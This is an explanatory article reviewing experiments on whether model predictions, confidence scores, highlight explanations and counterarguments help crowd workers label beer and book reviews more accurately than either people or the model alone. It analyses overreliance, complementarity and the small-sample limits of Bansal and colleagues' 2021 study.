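# Human-AI teams on sentiment labelling: do model explanations and counterarguments help people beat either alone?

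## The labelling task and what it means to beat either alone

Sentiment labelling means deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion. The texts are usually short, such as product reviews, and the simplest version has two labels, positive and negative. Language models do this cheaply and fairly well, but both they and people make mistakes. Researchers therefore use the task to study human-AI teams, in which a model recommends a label and a person makes the final decision. The task needs little expertise, so they can recruit hundreds of crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Researchers score answers against reference labels, which are often derived from the reviewer's rating.

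These experiments test whether a person working with the model labels more accurately than both the person alone and the model alone. Many of them also test whether it helps to show the person why the model made its recommendation, or arguments against it.

### What the person sees

Take an invented beer review:

> It poured a gorgeous deep amber with a creamy head, and the smell of toffee and orange peel was wonderful. But it tasted thin and unpleasantly sour, and I tipped half the glass down the sink.

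The answer key has this as negative. Suppose the model recommends "positive" with a confidence score of 68%, which is its stated probability that the prediction is right. A participant might then see any of four screens, depending on the condition:

- With no help, the screen holds the review and two buttons, "positive" and "negative".
- With the prediction and confidence, a marker also sits above the "positive" button and "68%" appears below it.
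- With a highlight explanation, "gorgeous", "creamy" and "wonderful" also light up in the colour of the "positive" button. These are the words that most influenced the prediction.
- With highlights plus a counterargument, "thin", "sour" and "down the sink" light up as well, in the colour of the "negative" button.

The layout follows Bansal, Wu and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), which set the question for most later work. One of their screens has the same structure as the beer example. It shows a book review that starts with praise but ends negatively, and the model wrongly recommends "positive". They say that without the counterargument, a participant could easily stop at the highlighted opening and overlook the ending. The counterargument on this screen is only a second set of coloured words, while other experiments use written arguments.

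Bansal and colleagues used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to choose the words for the highlights that came from their model. LIME makes many copies of the review, each with some words missing, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, with one weight per word, and copies close to the original count for more in the fit. If the predicted probability of "positive" drops whenever "wonderful" is missing, "wonderful" gets a large weight and is highlighted. The weights describe how the classifier behaves on text close to this one review, but they don't show whether its prediction is correct. In the beer example, the prediction is wrong even though "gorgeous" and "wonderful" did drive it.

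The confidence scores also need to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model is right at each score. If a model gives a hundred reviews a confidence of 70% and labels seventy of them correctly, it is well calibrated at that score. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Bansal and colleagues corrected their classifier's scores with isotonic regression. This method uses labelled reviews outside the training set to map each raw score to an observed success rate, and never maps a higher score to a lower rate.

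Calibration alone is a fairly weak property. A model that is right on 84% of reviews and displays "84%" beside every one is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help a person decide which reviews to check. To help with that, the score has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two properties in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* and found that better calibration did not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

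### Better than people, or better than both

A person working with a model achieves complementary performance when the two together are more accurate than either alone. In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) define this as the team having a strictly lower average loss than both the person alone and the model alone. For labels, the loss is the error rate.

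A team that beats people working alone is easy to mistake for one that also beats the model alone. In an earlier experiment that Bansal and colleagues cite, people who tried to spot deceptive reviews got 51.1% right alone and 74.6% right with a model's help. But the model alone got 87.0%, so anyone who wanted accurate labels would have done better to leave the people out. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. The explanations had moved people closer to the model's accuracy but not past it, with one possible exception, a 2005 study of book recommendations.

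The weaker result, that people do better with a model's help than without it, is still useful where the law or professional ethics rules out using the model alone. But it can't show that the person contributes anything to accuracy. If a model is much better than people, a participant who blindly accepts all its answers will also beat unassisted people.

### Right advice and wrong advice

Whether a team clears both bars depends on what people do when the model is right and what they do when it is wrong. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *r* the share of right advice that ends in a right label, and *c* the share of wrong advice that the person corrects. Then

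team accuracy = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*c*

The formula splits the reviews into those the model labels correctly and those it doesn't, then adds up the correct final labels in each group. With only two labels, a person who rejects wrong advice always gets the right answer, but with more labels they can reject one wrong answer and pick another, so *c* may be lower than the share of wrong advice that people reject.

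In this worked example, a model and unassisted people each label 1,000 reviews with 84% accuracy. The figures are invented, except for the model's accuracy, which Bansal and colleagues used for their reviews.

| Condition (invented figures) | Right labels where the model is right (840 reviews) | Right labels where the model is wrong (160 reviews) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 739 | 101 | 840 |
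| Prediction and confidence | 798 | 92 | 890 |
| Prediction, confidence and highlights | 815 | 75 | 890 |

With the prediction and confidence, *r* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.575, so the team scores 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.575 = 0.89, which is complementary performance. If adding highlights made people more inclined to accept whatever the model recommends, *r* might rise to 0.97 and *c* fall to 0.47, and the team would still score 0.89. Per 1,000 items, people would accept about 17 more of the model's right answers but correct about 17 fewer of its mistakes, so the score wouldn't show either change.

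How much *r* and *c* each affect overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. There are 840 reviews with right advice for every 160 with wrong advice, so a one-point change in *r* has the same effect as a change of 0.84/0.16 = 5.25 points in *c*. This ratio rises with the model's accuracy, reaching 19 when the model is 95% accurate. An explanation that makes people more compliant can therefore make them much worse at catching the model's errors without lowering overall accuracy. This matters most when the person is there to catch errors. Shi and colleagues make the same split using different symbols, and warn that human accuracy can stay flat while people become less accurate on the cases the model gets wrong.

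Measuring *c* is also difficult in practice. A model with 84% accuracy on a set of fifty reviews mislabels eight of them. Testing a thousand participants would give a precise estimate of how people handle those eight reviews, but not of how they would handle other reviews the model mislabels.

People can lose points through overreliance, which is accepting the model's advice when it is wrong, or underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use these definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. With two labels, the raw rate of overreliance is 1 − *c* and the raw rate of underreliance is 1 − *r*.

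The raw rate of overreliance overstates the influence of the advice. In the invented example, people who saw highlights gave the model's wrong label on 53% of the reviews where it erred. Unassisted people got 37% of those same reviews wrong, since a review that misleads a classifier may well mislead a reader too. The advice and highlights together account for the other 16 points. When people saw only the prediction and confidence, the advice accounted for about 5.6 points. So it helps to know how often unassisted people err on the same items, and experiments estimate this in two ways.

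Researchers can measure how people perform without advice by giving the reviews to a separate unassisted group, as Bansal and colleagues did, or by having each participant answer before and after seeing the advice. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the second method. It permits a stricter definition of overreliance, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only when a person starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches. If the first answer already matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the model or simply agreed with it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the model's answer given that it differs from their own.

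Hemmer and colleagues, who asked people to answer before and again after seeing a recommendation, concede that the order of steps may change how people behave, because someone who sees a recommendation at the outset may put less thought into the task. Results from such experiments may therefore not carry over to a screen that shows the recommendation from the start.

How often people agree with the model doesn't show whether the team beats the person or the model alone. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) examines which team accuracies are possible for a given share of accepted advice. By the same reasoning, if a model is 84% accurate and there are two labels, a person who accepts 84% of its recommendations could score 100% by rejecting only wrong ones, or 68% by rejecting only right ones. In the worked example, highlights raise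 agreement from about 87% to 90% without changing accuracy.

### When two partners have something to offer each other

The room for improvement exists before anyone sees any advice, and it depends on which reviews each partner gets wrong. To measure it, Shi and colleagues define the opportunity as the share of items on which the person is right and the model wrong, and the risk as the share on which the person is wrong and the model right.

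Hybridisation means using a rule to take each item's final label from either the model or a person. In the ideal case, a best possible selector picks a right answer whenever either of them gives one. Its accuracy equals the model's accuracy plus the opportunity, and also the person's accuracy plus the risk, so its gain over the better partner is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. No real rule achieves this, because the selector needs the answer key, but its accuracy is a target for real rules.

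For the unassisted people in the worked example, the opportunity is 101 reviews in 1,000. The risk is also 101, because partners of equal accuracy always have equal opportunity and risk. The best possible selector would score about 94%. The team that saw the prediction and confidence scored 89%, achieving roughly half of the available gain.

Equal accuracy does not guarantee any of this. Suppose the person and the model each score 84% and err on the same 160 reviews. Then opportunity and risk are both zero, and the selector also scores 84%. With only two labels, the partners would give identical answers to every review, so there would be no disagreements for an explanation to help resolve. If they never err on the same review, the selector scores 100%, and if their errors are statistically independent, it scores about 97%. The selector in the worked example scores below 97% because both partners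 get 59 reviews wrong, compared with about 26 if their errors were independent. Shi and colleagues measure this overlap as excess joint error, which is the share of items that both get wrong minus the share expected under independence.

A person who reconsiders after seeing the model's advice can in principle do better than the selector, which only chooses between their two answers. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 invented decisions. The model gets 13 wrong and the person 15, including 5 that both get wrong, so a perfect choice between their answers would still leave 5 errors. The imagined team makes 9 errors. Compared with the model alone, it makes 3 of the 8 corrections the person could have supplied, solves 3 of the 5 problems that both got wrong, and spoils 2 answers the model had right. In two-label sentiment tasks, problems that both get wrong are hard to fix because both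 have chosen the same label, so the recommendation only confirms the person's mistake. Something else on the screen would have to prompt a second look, which is one reason to think counterarguments might help.

According to Hemmer and colleagues, a person and a model may err on different items because they have different information or because they differ in their ability to use the same information. The researchers tested each possibility in an experiment.

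In the test of information, 101 participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then with a model's prediction. The model used tabular data such as location and size, and about half the participants also saw a photograph that the model lacked. The model's average error was $163,080. With its prediction, participants without the photograph had an average error of $160,095, which was not a significant improvement on the model alone. Those with the photograph had an average error of $148,009, which was a significant improvement. Working alone, the participants with the photograph were off by about $200,500 on average, so a clearly less accurate partner can still improve the team's estimates if it has information the other lacks.

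In the test of capabilities, 144 participants sorted 15 distorted images into 16 classes, with help from one of two models. Each model alone got 26.7% of the images wrong (four of the 15), and people alone got about 30% wrong. The researchers had trained one model, the complementary one, to do well on images that people find hard, so its mistakes overlapped less with human ones. Teams with the ordinary model got 24.7% wrong, and teams with the complementary model got 14.6% wrong. This clearly shows that solo accuracy doesn't determine team accuracy. However, the researchers picked the 15 images so that the two models would have equal error rates and different mistakes. The result therefore shows how much people can benefit from complementary errors when they exist, but gives little evidence of how often such errors occur unplanned. People also lost some of the benefit by overriding the complementary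 model on images where it was right.

When a person and a model label a review, they read the same words, so a team's advantage must come mostly from their different capabilities rather than different information. A person may notice that "Then I drank it" reverses the praise before it, while a classifier gives that praise too much weight. A classifier may correctly label a review that a tired participant skims.

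## Beer and book reviews, 2021: did the teams beat people and the model?

Bansal, Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations could do more than they had in earlier studies, where they helped people but left the model alone ahead. Bansal (2021), in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment as a chapter, lists eight recent studies with this pattern. The table shows five of them:

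| Task and measure | People alone | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, 2019 (accuracy) | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Fake hotel reviews, 2020 (accuracy) | 54.6% | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| Income category (accuracy) | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 74% | 75% |
| House prices (average error, lower is better) | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 |

Where a study had several experiments, Bansal chose the one in which people and the model performed most alike. This choice should have favoured the teams, but they still did not outperform both people alone and the model alone.

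Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews shows how this can happen. They used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them genuine and half faked by crowd workers. They trained a simple classifier on 80% of the reviews, using only the words each review contained, and kept the rest for testing people. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Beyond AI advice*. In the unassisted group, 80 participants judged 20 reviews each, and their accuracy was barely better than chance, so almost anything that made people defer to the model would raise their score.

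Some of Lai and Tan's participants saw a heatmap that coloured words by their influence on the prediction, and others saw one that coloured randomly chosen words. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) estimated that the real heatmap raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13) and the random one by about 7 (3 to 10). Much of the benefit therefore seems to have depended little on which words were highlighted.

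Bansal and colleagues suggested two reasons why earlier teams had not beaten the model. The models were often so much more accurate than people that there were few mistakes a person could catch. The set-up may also have pushed people towards crude strategies such as always trusting the model, for instance by hiding the model's uncertainty or giving people no incentive to do better.

So they designed a test in which people and the model had similar accuracy. They acknowledged that a much weaker partner can still help if its errors are independent, but thought complementary performance would be easier to observe when the partners were about equally accurate. If explanations couldn't help a team beat both partners here, they were even less likely to do so when one partner was much more accurate than the other.

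### Fifty reviews and a bonus for beating the model

The researchers first ran a pilot with 50 beer reviews and a logistic regression classifier, a simple model that adds up word weights. Each of three conditions had 50 workers. Highlights didn't significantly change overall accuracy, and participants were confused when the highlighted words seemed unrelated to what the model did, so better explanations might still help.

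The main experiment used a stronger model, RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. The researchers trained one copy further on beer reviews and another on Amazon book reviews. LIME produced the highlights, because human judges in a separate comparison had consistently ranked RoBERTa with LIME above the other combinations. A third task, with questions from a law-school admission test, used written explanations instead.

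The researchers then chose 50 test reviews per dataset. They left out ambiguous reviews, because they couldn't measure accuracy without a clear right answer. They also selected the reviews so that the model would label 84% of them correctly, with equal rates of false positives and false negatives. This was close to human accuracy, which was 87% for beer and 85% for books among pilot workers.

Each participant worked in one condition. One group labelled the reviews unassisted, another saw the model's prediction and confidence score, and a third also saw highlights for the predicted label. Three more groups saw displays that included counterarguments for some or all reviews.

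Participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had to be in the United States, have a good record on at least 1,000 earlier tasks, and label four of six practice reviews correctly. The researchers excluded anyone who typically took less than two seconds per review or gave every review the same label. They report 93 to 101 remaining participants per condition, although Berger and colleagues count only 88 in the released data for one of the beer conditions. The paper gives 566 (beer) and 552 (books) as the numbers recruited before exclusions, but these are probably the numbers who remained, because six groups of about the reported size add up to those totals.

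All participants assigned to a dataset saw the same 50 reviews in the same order. After each answer, the screen showed whether they were right and updated their running score. The model appeared as a character called Marvin that hovered over the button it recommended. Participants took about 17 seconds per review and about 13 minutes for the whole session.

The payment scheme gave people a reason to do better than Marvin. Everyone earned $0.50 for taking part, $0.25 for a closing survey and $0.05 for each correct label. Those who got more than 90% right also earned a $0.50 bonus, or $1.00 if they got more than 95% right. Someone who copied every recommendation would get 42 reviews right and earn $2.85, with no bonus. The lower bonus required 46 right answers, so a participant starting from Marvin's answers had to correct at least four of its eight mistakes without changing any of its right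 answers.

### Accuracy with and without help

People who saw the prediction and confidence score were more accurate than the model on both datasets, and more accurate than unassisted people:

| Who labelled the reviews | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 82% | 88% |
| Model alone | 84% | 84% |
| People with prediction and confidence | 89% | about 90% |
| People with highlights for the predicted label as well | 88% | about 91% |

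Bansal and colleagues give the beer figures directly. The 88% unassisted accuracy for books comes from Berger and colleagues. Bansal and colleagues report that the prediction and confidence score raised unassisted accuracy by a relative 2.2%, which takes 88% to about 90%. The figure for highlights adds a one-point difference that Guo and colleagues estimated from the data.

On beer reviews, people shown the model's prediction and confidence score beat unassisted people by 7 points, a gap much too large to be explained by chance differences between the workers in each group. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 5 points in the assisted group and 9 points in the unassisted group. With a little over 90 people in each group, the 95% intervals for the mean scores are about 88% to 90% and about 80% to 84%.

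Bansal and colleagues report significance tests between the displays, but none comparing a team with the model's 84%. For that comparison they rely on a chart of averages and confidence intervals. The missing test hardly matters for beer reviews, because the model's score on these 50 reviews is a fixed number and a confidence interval of 88% to 90% is well above it.

On book reviews, people alone were more accurate than the model, so a team had to beat people to achieve complementary performance. Teams scored 90%, clearly better than the model but only about two points above people's 88%. Bansal and colleagues count this as complementary performance but don't report a test of the gain over people. If individual scores varied as much as they did on beer reviews, the 95% interval for that gain would run from about zero to four points. It would be narrower if the more accurate book participants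 also varied less. The gain on books is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the gain on beer.

### Why the model helped less on books

Bansal and colleagues say the gain was smaller because the model's mistakes correlated more strongly with people's mistakes on books than on the other tasks. They support this with a chart that sorts the reviews by how many unassisted people got them right. It shows a fair number of beer reviews that people struggled with and the model labelled correctly, but few such book reviews.

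But the same chart shows that most people got most of the model's book mistakes right, which suggests that their errors didn't overlap much. Using the released data, Berger and colleagues paired unassisted participants with the model and found that they disagreed on 22% of book judgements, the lowest rate in the ten datasets they studied. With only two labels, either the person or the model must be right whenever they disagree. People were also four points more accurate than the model, so out of every 100 judgements, only the person was right in about 13 and only the model in about 9. Both were wrong in about 3, compared with about 2 if their errors had been independent, given error rates of about 12% for people and 16% for the model. These numbers are calculated from rounded percentages, so each could be off by about a point.

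On these numbers, the book teams were limited mainly by how few human errors the model could correct, about 9 per 100 judgements. On beer reviews it could correct at least 12, because people made more mistakes and disagreed with the model at least as often. People and the model rarely got the same book review wrong, so it would be misleading to describe the difference as a stronger overlap of errors.

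This can't be the full explanation, because the book teams also achieved a smaller share of their possible gain. Someone who always chose correctly between the person's answer and the model's would have scored about 97% on books, 9 points above unassisted people, and the teams gained about 2 of those points. On beer reviews, the same perfect choice would have scored at least 94%, at least 10 points above the model, and the teams gained 5.

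Bansal and colleagues suggest that book participants learned to disregard the model because they saw its mistakes, which were mostly obvious to them, and rarely saw it succeed where they had failed. One participant reported trying the model's advice for a few rounds, giving up after two wrong answers and then reading every review carefully. A beer participant, by contrast, got several reviews wrong unaided and then began accepting the model's recommendation every time.

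The survey gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. In a coded sample of participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI, about 30% of book participants said they had mostly ignored it, compared with 23% of beer participants. With roughly 150 answers per dataset, this 7-point gap could easily be due to chance. Among participants who saw only the prediction and confidence score, 49% rated the help useful on books, compared with 57% on beer.

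A team can benefit from the model's answer without people seeing it. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and the model label each item separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. In their reanalysis, this was more accurate on both beer and book reviews than showing people the model's prediction and confidence score, although the advantage on beer was probably under one percentage point. The procedure needs a second reader for 22% of the book reviews. The result is consistent with the calculation above, in which the book teams missed most of the available gain.

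### What highlights added to the confidence score

The experiment was originally meant to test explanations, but they didn't measurably improve accuracy over the prediction and confidence score alone. On beer reviews, accuracy was slightly lower with highlights for the predicted label (88% against 89%, p = 0.24). On book reviews, it was slightly higher (p = 0.22). Neither difference is statistically significant, even without the correction for multiple tests that Bansal and colleagues used.

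Guo and colleagues later estimated how much accuracy changed under each of the four explanation displays. All figures are percentage-point differences from the prediction and confidence score alone, with 95% intervals:

| What the display added | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights for the predicted label | −1 (−2 to 0) | +1 (0 to +2) |
| Highlights for both labels | −2 (−3 to −1) | 0 (−1 to +1.4) |
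| Adaptive explanation, model's highlights | −1 (−2 to 0) | +1 (0 to +2) |
| Adaptive explanation, expert's highlights | 0 (−1 to +1) | 0 (−1 to +1) |

Of the eight comparisons, only one has an interval that excludes zero at this level of rounding, and in that one the display made people less accurate. A single such result among eight is weak evidence.

This null result doesn't prove that highlights have no effect, but it limits how large the effect can be, at least on these reviews. For beer, a benefit of one point or more looks unlikely. The standard deviations that Bansal and colleagues report give an interval of about −2.6 to +0.6 points, which is slightly wider than the one Guo and colleagues found but supports the same conclusion. For books, a benefit of up to two points is still possible. A gain that size would matter, because the team without highlights got only about 10 reviews in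 100 wrong, and two points would remove a fifth of those errors.

One possible reason for the small benefit is that the confidence score was already a good guide to the model's mistakes. In both datasets, seven of the model's eight errors fell among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence. A participant could have accepted the other 25 recommendations without reading the reviews and got 24 right. Labelling the remaining 25 at the average unassisted beer accuracy of 82% would bring the total to about 44.5 out of 50, or 89%, which is what the beer team scored. This comparison is rough, because people may well be less accurate than usual on the low-confidence reviews. But it shows that a simple rule based on the confidence score could have produced much of the gain.

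Some participants described a rule of this kind. Of the 409 survey answers Bansal analysed across the three tasks, 90 mentioned using the confidence score, and 24 of those gave a threshold below which the person was wary of Marvin. The average threshold was 83% for beer and 89% for books, and the model's median confidence was about 89% on both. People mentioned the score about as often when they also had explanations, so the highlights don't seem to have replaced it. The most common approach, described in 190 answers, was to look at Marvin's recommendation first and then read the text with it in mind.

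Guo and colleagues argue more generally that a highlight explanation is computed from the review and the model's prediction, which are both already on the screen. A reader who could extract everything relevant from the review would therefore learn nothing new from it. Highlights can help real people only by drawing their attention to text they would otherwise have missed or misjudged.

To see whether the explanations could add useful information, Guo and colleagues calculated how well a perfectly rational decision-maker could label the items from people's decisions alone, and then from those decisions plus the explanation. For the beer and book reviews, adding the explanation hardly improved the score, except with highlights for the predicted label on books. For the fake hotel reviews, heatmaps and similar example reviews could supply between a quarter and two-fifths of the improvement possible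 beyond people's own decisions. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who had run this analysis beforehand would have predicted that explanations would fail on the sentiment task.

The analysis was run after the outcome was known, and with only 50 reviews per dataset, its estimates can't be very precise. Still, it accounts for the contrast between the two tasks. People can hardly tell a fake hotel review from a real one, so almost any hint helps, but they can usually tell whether a reviewer liked a beer.

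On beer reviews, compared with the confidence score alone, highlights for the predicted label made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The highlights seem to have reduced underreliance but increased overreliance, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, leaving the average near zero. On books, people who saw the highlights did about 5% better on the reviews that the model got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's obvious mistakes on books had made people wary. The evidence comes from very few reviews. If the 5% means percentage points, the improvement on books amounts to 0.4 of a review per participant.

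### Eight mistakes per dataset

The experiment's biggest limitation is its small number of reviews. Its results on how people handle wrong advice come from only 16 reviews, eight per dataset, that the model got wrong. The confidence intervals above don't account for how the results would vary with other reviews.

Each review is worth 2 percentage points of accuracy, so a single one can visibly affect the results. If the highlights on one beer review that the model mislabelled led half the participants to accept a mistake they would otherwise have corrected, the group's accuracy would fall by one point. That is the entire difference between highlights and the confidence score alone on beer. Using two datasets gives some protection against such accidents. The estimated effects of highlights were in opposite directions on the two, which is a good reason not to give either much weight.

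The researchers also chose the reviews in a way that favoured teamwork. They kept reviews that people found unambiguous, then fixed the model's accuracy at 84%. Such a set is likely to contain model mistakes that people can easily spot, which a team needs to beat the model. This was deliberate, and it makes sense for testing explanations, which can't help a team correct errors that neither partner could catch. But the 5-point gain over the model on beer reviews is weak evidence of how often people would improve on a classifier in ordinary use. A classifier might be far more accurate on a random sample of reviews, or make its mistakes on reviews that people also find confusing.

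Matching people's accuracy to the model's was difficult. Pilot workers labelled 87% of beer reviews correctly, but unassisted participants in the main experiment managed only 82%. On book reviews, accuracy rose from 85% in the pilot to 88%. The researchers seem to have measured pilot accuracy before making the final selection of reviews, so the changes may reflect different reviews. But choosing unambiguous reviews should have made the beer task easier. If the reviews were the same and the pilot workers varied as much as the later participants, the 5-point drop would be more than three standard errors, too large to explain by chance alone.

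The discrepancy affects how impressive the beer result is. The team scored 7 points higher than the main experiment's unassisted group and 5 points higher than the model. But it scored only 2 points higher than the pilot workers, who beat the model on their own, and that gain is about the same as the one on books. The main experiment's group is the right comparison because the researchers randomly assigned people to it from the same pool and gave them the same reviews. Still, the size of the gain evidently depends a good deal on who labels the reviews and which reviews they get.

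Participants also learned the right answer after every review, so they could find out within minutes how far to trust Marvin. Most people labelling new reviews at work wouldn't get this feedback. Everyone in a dataset also saw the reviews in the same order, and so saw Marvin's mistakes at the same points. The book participant who stopped relying on Marvin after two wrong answers might have continued if those reviews had come later. The order could therefore explain some of the difference in reliance between beer and books, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

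No group in the main experiment saw the prediction without its confidence score. Bansal and colleagues left this condition out because most models can produce a confidence score, and the researchers wanted to know whether explanations add anything to it. That comparison is demanding and sensible, but it doesn't show how much of the 7-point gain on beer came from the score rather than the bare recommendation, or whether highlights would have helped people who had no score.

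## Counterarguments in the beer and book review experiment

When the model is wrong, the words highlighted to support its prediction are the ones most likely to mislead a reader. Bansal and colleagues hoped that also highlighting words for the opposite label would help people catch the model's mistakes.

### Highlights for both labels

The two-sided display colours the words that support each label. One run of LIME produces both sets, because each word's weight can count for or against a label. The counterargument therefore consists of words that pushed the same model towards the other label, and is not a second opinion. If "down the sink" had no effect on the classifier's prediction, LIME gives the phrase almost no weight and the display leaves it unmarked, even if its meaning is obvious to a person.

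In their pilot, Bansal and colleagues showed some workers one-sided highlights, some two-sided highlights, and some only the prediction and confidence score. One-sided highlights made people slightly more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Two-sided highlights weakened both effects, presumably because they encouraged people to consider the other label. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with one-sided highlights, but neither kind of highlight changed it significantly.

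Psychologists had already found that people tend to agree with a claim once someone has explained it, even if the explanation is wrong. The pilot suggests that highlights can mislead people into accepting a wrong prediction even when they accurately show the reasons for it. Its classifier added up word weights, and the researchers used those weights to choose the highlights, so the marked words were the actual reasons for each prediction.

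### Showing the counterargument only when confidence is low

The pilot results suggested using two-sided highlights where the model is wrong and one-sided highlights where it is right. Nobody knows in advance which reviews those are, but models tend to make more mistakes when their confidence is low. Bansal and colleagues used this to design the adaptive explanation, which works as follows:

1. Find the median of the model's confidence scores on the 50 reviews. It was 89.2% for beer and 88.9% for books.
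2. If a review's score is above the median, highlight only the words for the recommended label.
3. If the score is below the median, highlight the words for both labels.

They compared this to an efficient assistant who admits doubts and argues for alternatives only when unsure. Using the median put 25 reviews on each side, and the model's errors happened to divide in the same way on both datasets:

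| Model's confidence | Highlights shown | Model right | Model wrong | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | Recommended label only | 24 | 1 | 96% |
| Below the median | Both labels | 18 | 7 | 72% |

In theory, the adaptive rule is a clear improvement on showing two-sided highlights for every review. A counterargument helps if it leads someone to reject a wrong recommendation and hurts if it leads them to reject a right one. When every review has two-sided highlights, people see counterarguments to 8 wrong recommendations and 42 right ones, so losing one percentage point of accuracy where the model is right cancels a gain of 5.25 points where it is wrong. The adaptive rule still shows counterarguments to 7 of the 8 wrong recommendations but to only 18 of the right ones, so a one-point loss on those reviews cancels a gain of about 2.6 points.

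Even so, most of the counterarguments participants saw were for the wrong label. They got feedback after every review, so some may have learned that the second colour usually marked evidence for the wrong label. The rule also gave them no new information about the model's confidence, because the score was already on the screen.

### Final accuracy

None of the displays with counterarguments significantly improved final accuracy. The table shows the tests that Bansal and colleagues report, including those for the law-school questions discussed below:

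| Comparison | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided against two-sided explanations | One-sided ahead, p = 0.40 | One-sided ahead, p = 0.42 | One-sided ahead, p = 0.68 |
| Adaptive explanations against confidence score alone | Adaptive behind, p = 0.31 | Adaptive ahead, p = 0.28 | Adaptive ahead, p = 0.87 |
| Expert's highlights against model's highlights, both adaptive | Expert's ahead, p = 0.19 | Expert's behind, p = 0.43 | Not compared |

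They don't report a test of two-sided highlights against the confidence score alone, the comparison where Guo and colleagues later estimated a loss of two points on beer. The reported tests still allow an approximation. On beer, one-sided highlights were 1.18 standard errors behind the confidence score, and two-sided highlights were another 0.85 behind that. If the standard errors were similar, the total gap is about two standard errors, or p ≈ 0.04 before any correction for multiple tests. This is weak evidence that showing two-sided highlights on every beer review did some harm.

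The other null results don't rule out a useful effect on the model's errors. If scores in the adaptive group varied about as much as they did with one-sided highlights, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.2 percentage points in overall accuracy, or 1.1 reviews per person. People would have had to correct 16 percentage points more of the seven low-confidence errors to gain that much, without rejecting any more of the model's right recommendations. A smaller improvement could easily have gone undetected.

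### When the model was right and when it was wrong

The main experiment repeated the pilot's pattern on beer reviews and law-school questions. For beer, the overall scores allow a rough estimate of how much overreliance increased. People with one-sided highlights scored about one percentage point lower than people with only the confidence score, a difference of half a review out of 50. They did better on the reviews the model got right, so they must have lost more than half a review on the eight it got wrong, which means they corrected at least 6 percentage points fewer of its errors. If their accuracy where the model was right rose by one point, they corrected about 11 points fewer. These estimates are only as reliable as the one-point difference in overall scores, which was not significant.

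Books were the exception. One-sided highlights led the confidence score alone by roughly one point there, and most of that lead came from the 5% improvement on the model's errors, if the 5% means percentage points. Bansal and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may have made participants wary, and they also mention the number of answer options as a possible influence. The number of options might help explain a difference between books and the law-school questions, but not between books and beer, since both kinds of review have two labels.

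Adaptive explanations worked as intended for beer reviews. People using them were more accurate than with one-sided highlights when the model was wrong, and more accurate than with two-sided highlights when it was right. The effect was smaller on the other tasks.

The change is easier to see in how often people agreed with the model. Below the confidence threshold, people with adaptive explanations agreed with it less often than people with one-sided explanations on all three tasks. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the adaptive display seemed to encourage people to consider the model's advice when its confidence was high and to solve the task themselves when it was low. On the reviews, the model was correct 96% of the time above the threshold and 72% of the time below it, so less agreement at low confidence is an improvement only if people reject the seven recommendations that are wrong.

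Final accuracy suggests that they did so only partly. Adaptive and one-sided highlights led to almost the same accuracy. Compared with the confidence score alone, they were 1.02 and 1.18 standard errors lower on beer reviews, respectively, and 1.08 and 1.23 higher on book reviews. The two displays are identical above the threshold, so the difference in agreement below it had almost no net effect on accuracy. With only two labels, rejecting a wrong recommendation adds a correct answer and rejecting a correct one removes one, so about half of the extra rejections must have been of wrong recommendations.

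An even split is better than random rejection would have produced. Only 28% of the low-confidence recommendations were wrong, so about 72% of extra rejections made at random would have been mistakes. An even split means that the counterarguments raised the rejection rate about 2.6 times as much for wrong recommendations as for right ones, just enough for the correct extra rejections to offset the mistaken ones. The estimates are too noisy to establish this precisely, but they are consistent with the counterarguments making people somewhat better at telling good advice from bad while also making them reject more good advice.

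### Highlights chosen by a person

Pilot workers had asked for better explanations, so Bansal and colleagues also tested the adaptive rule with highlights that one of the researchers chose. For each review, this "expert" picked one short, convincing passage for each label, whereas LIME usually marked several scattered phrases.

Participants preferred the expert's highlights. On beer reviews, 53% rated them useful, compared with 38% for the model's highlights under the same rule. On books, it was 50% and 40%. People who saw the expert's highlights were also more likely to find the model's help as a whole useful than people who saw only the prediction and confidence score (70% against 57% on beer, 65% against 49% on books). Bansal and colleagues didn't test these differences for significance, because they hadn't specified hypotheses about the ratings in advance. With almost a hundred people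 per group, gaps of 13 and 16 points in the same direction are unlikely to be entirely due to chance.

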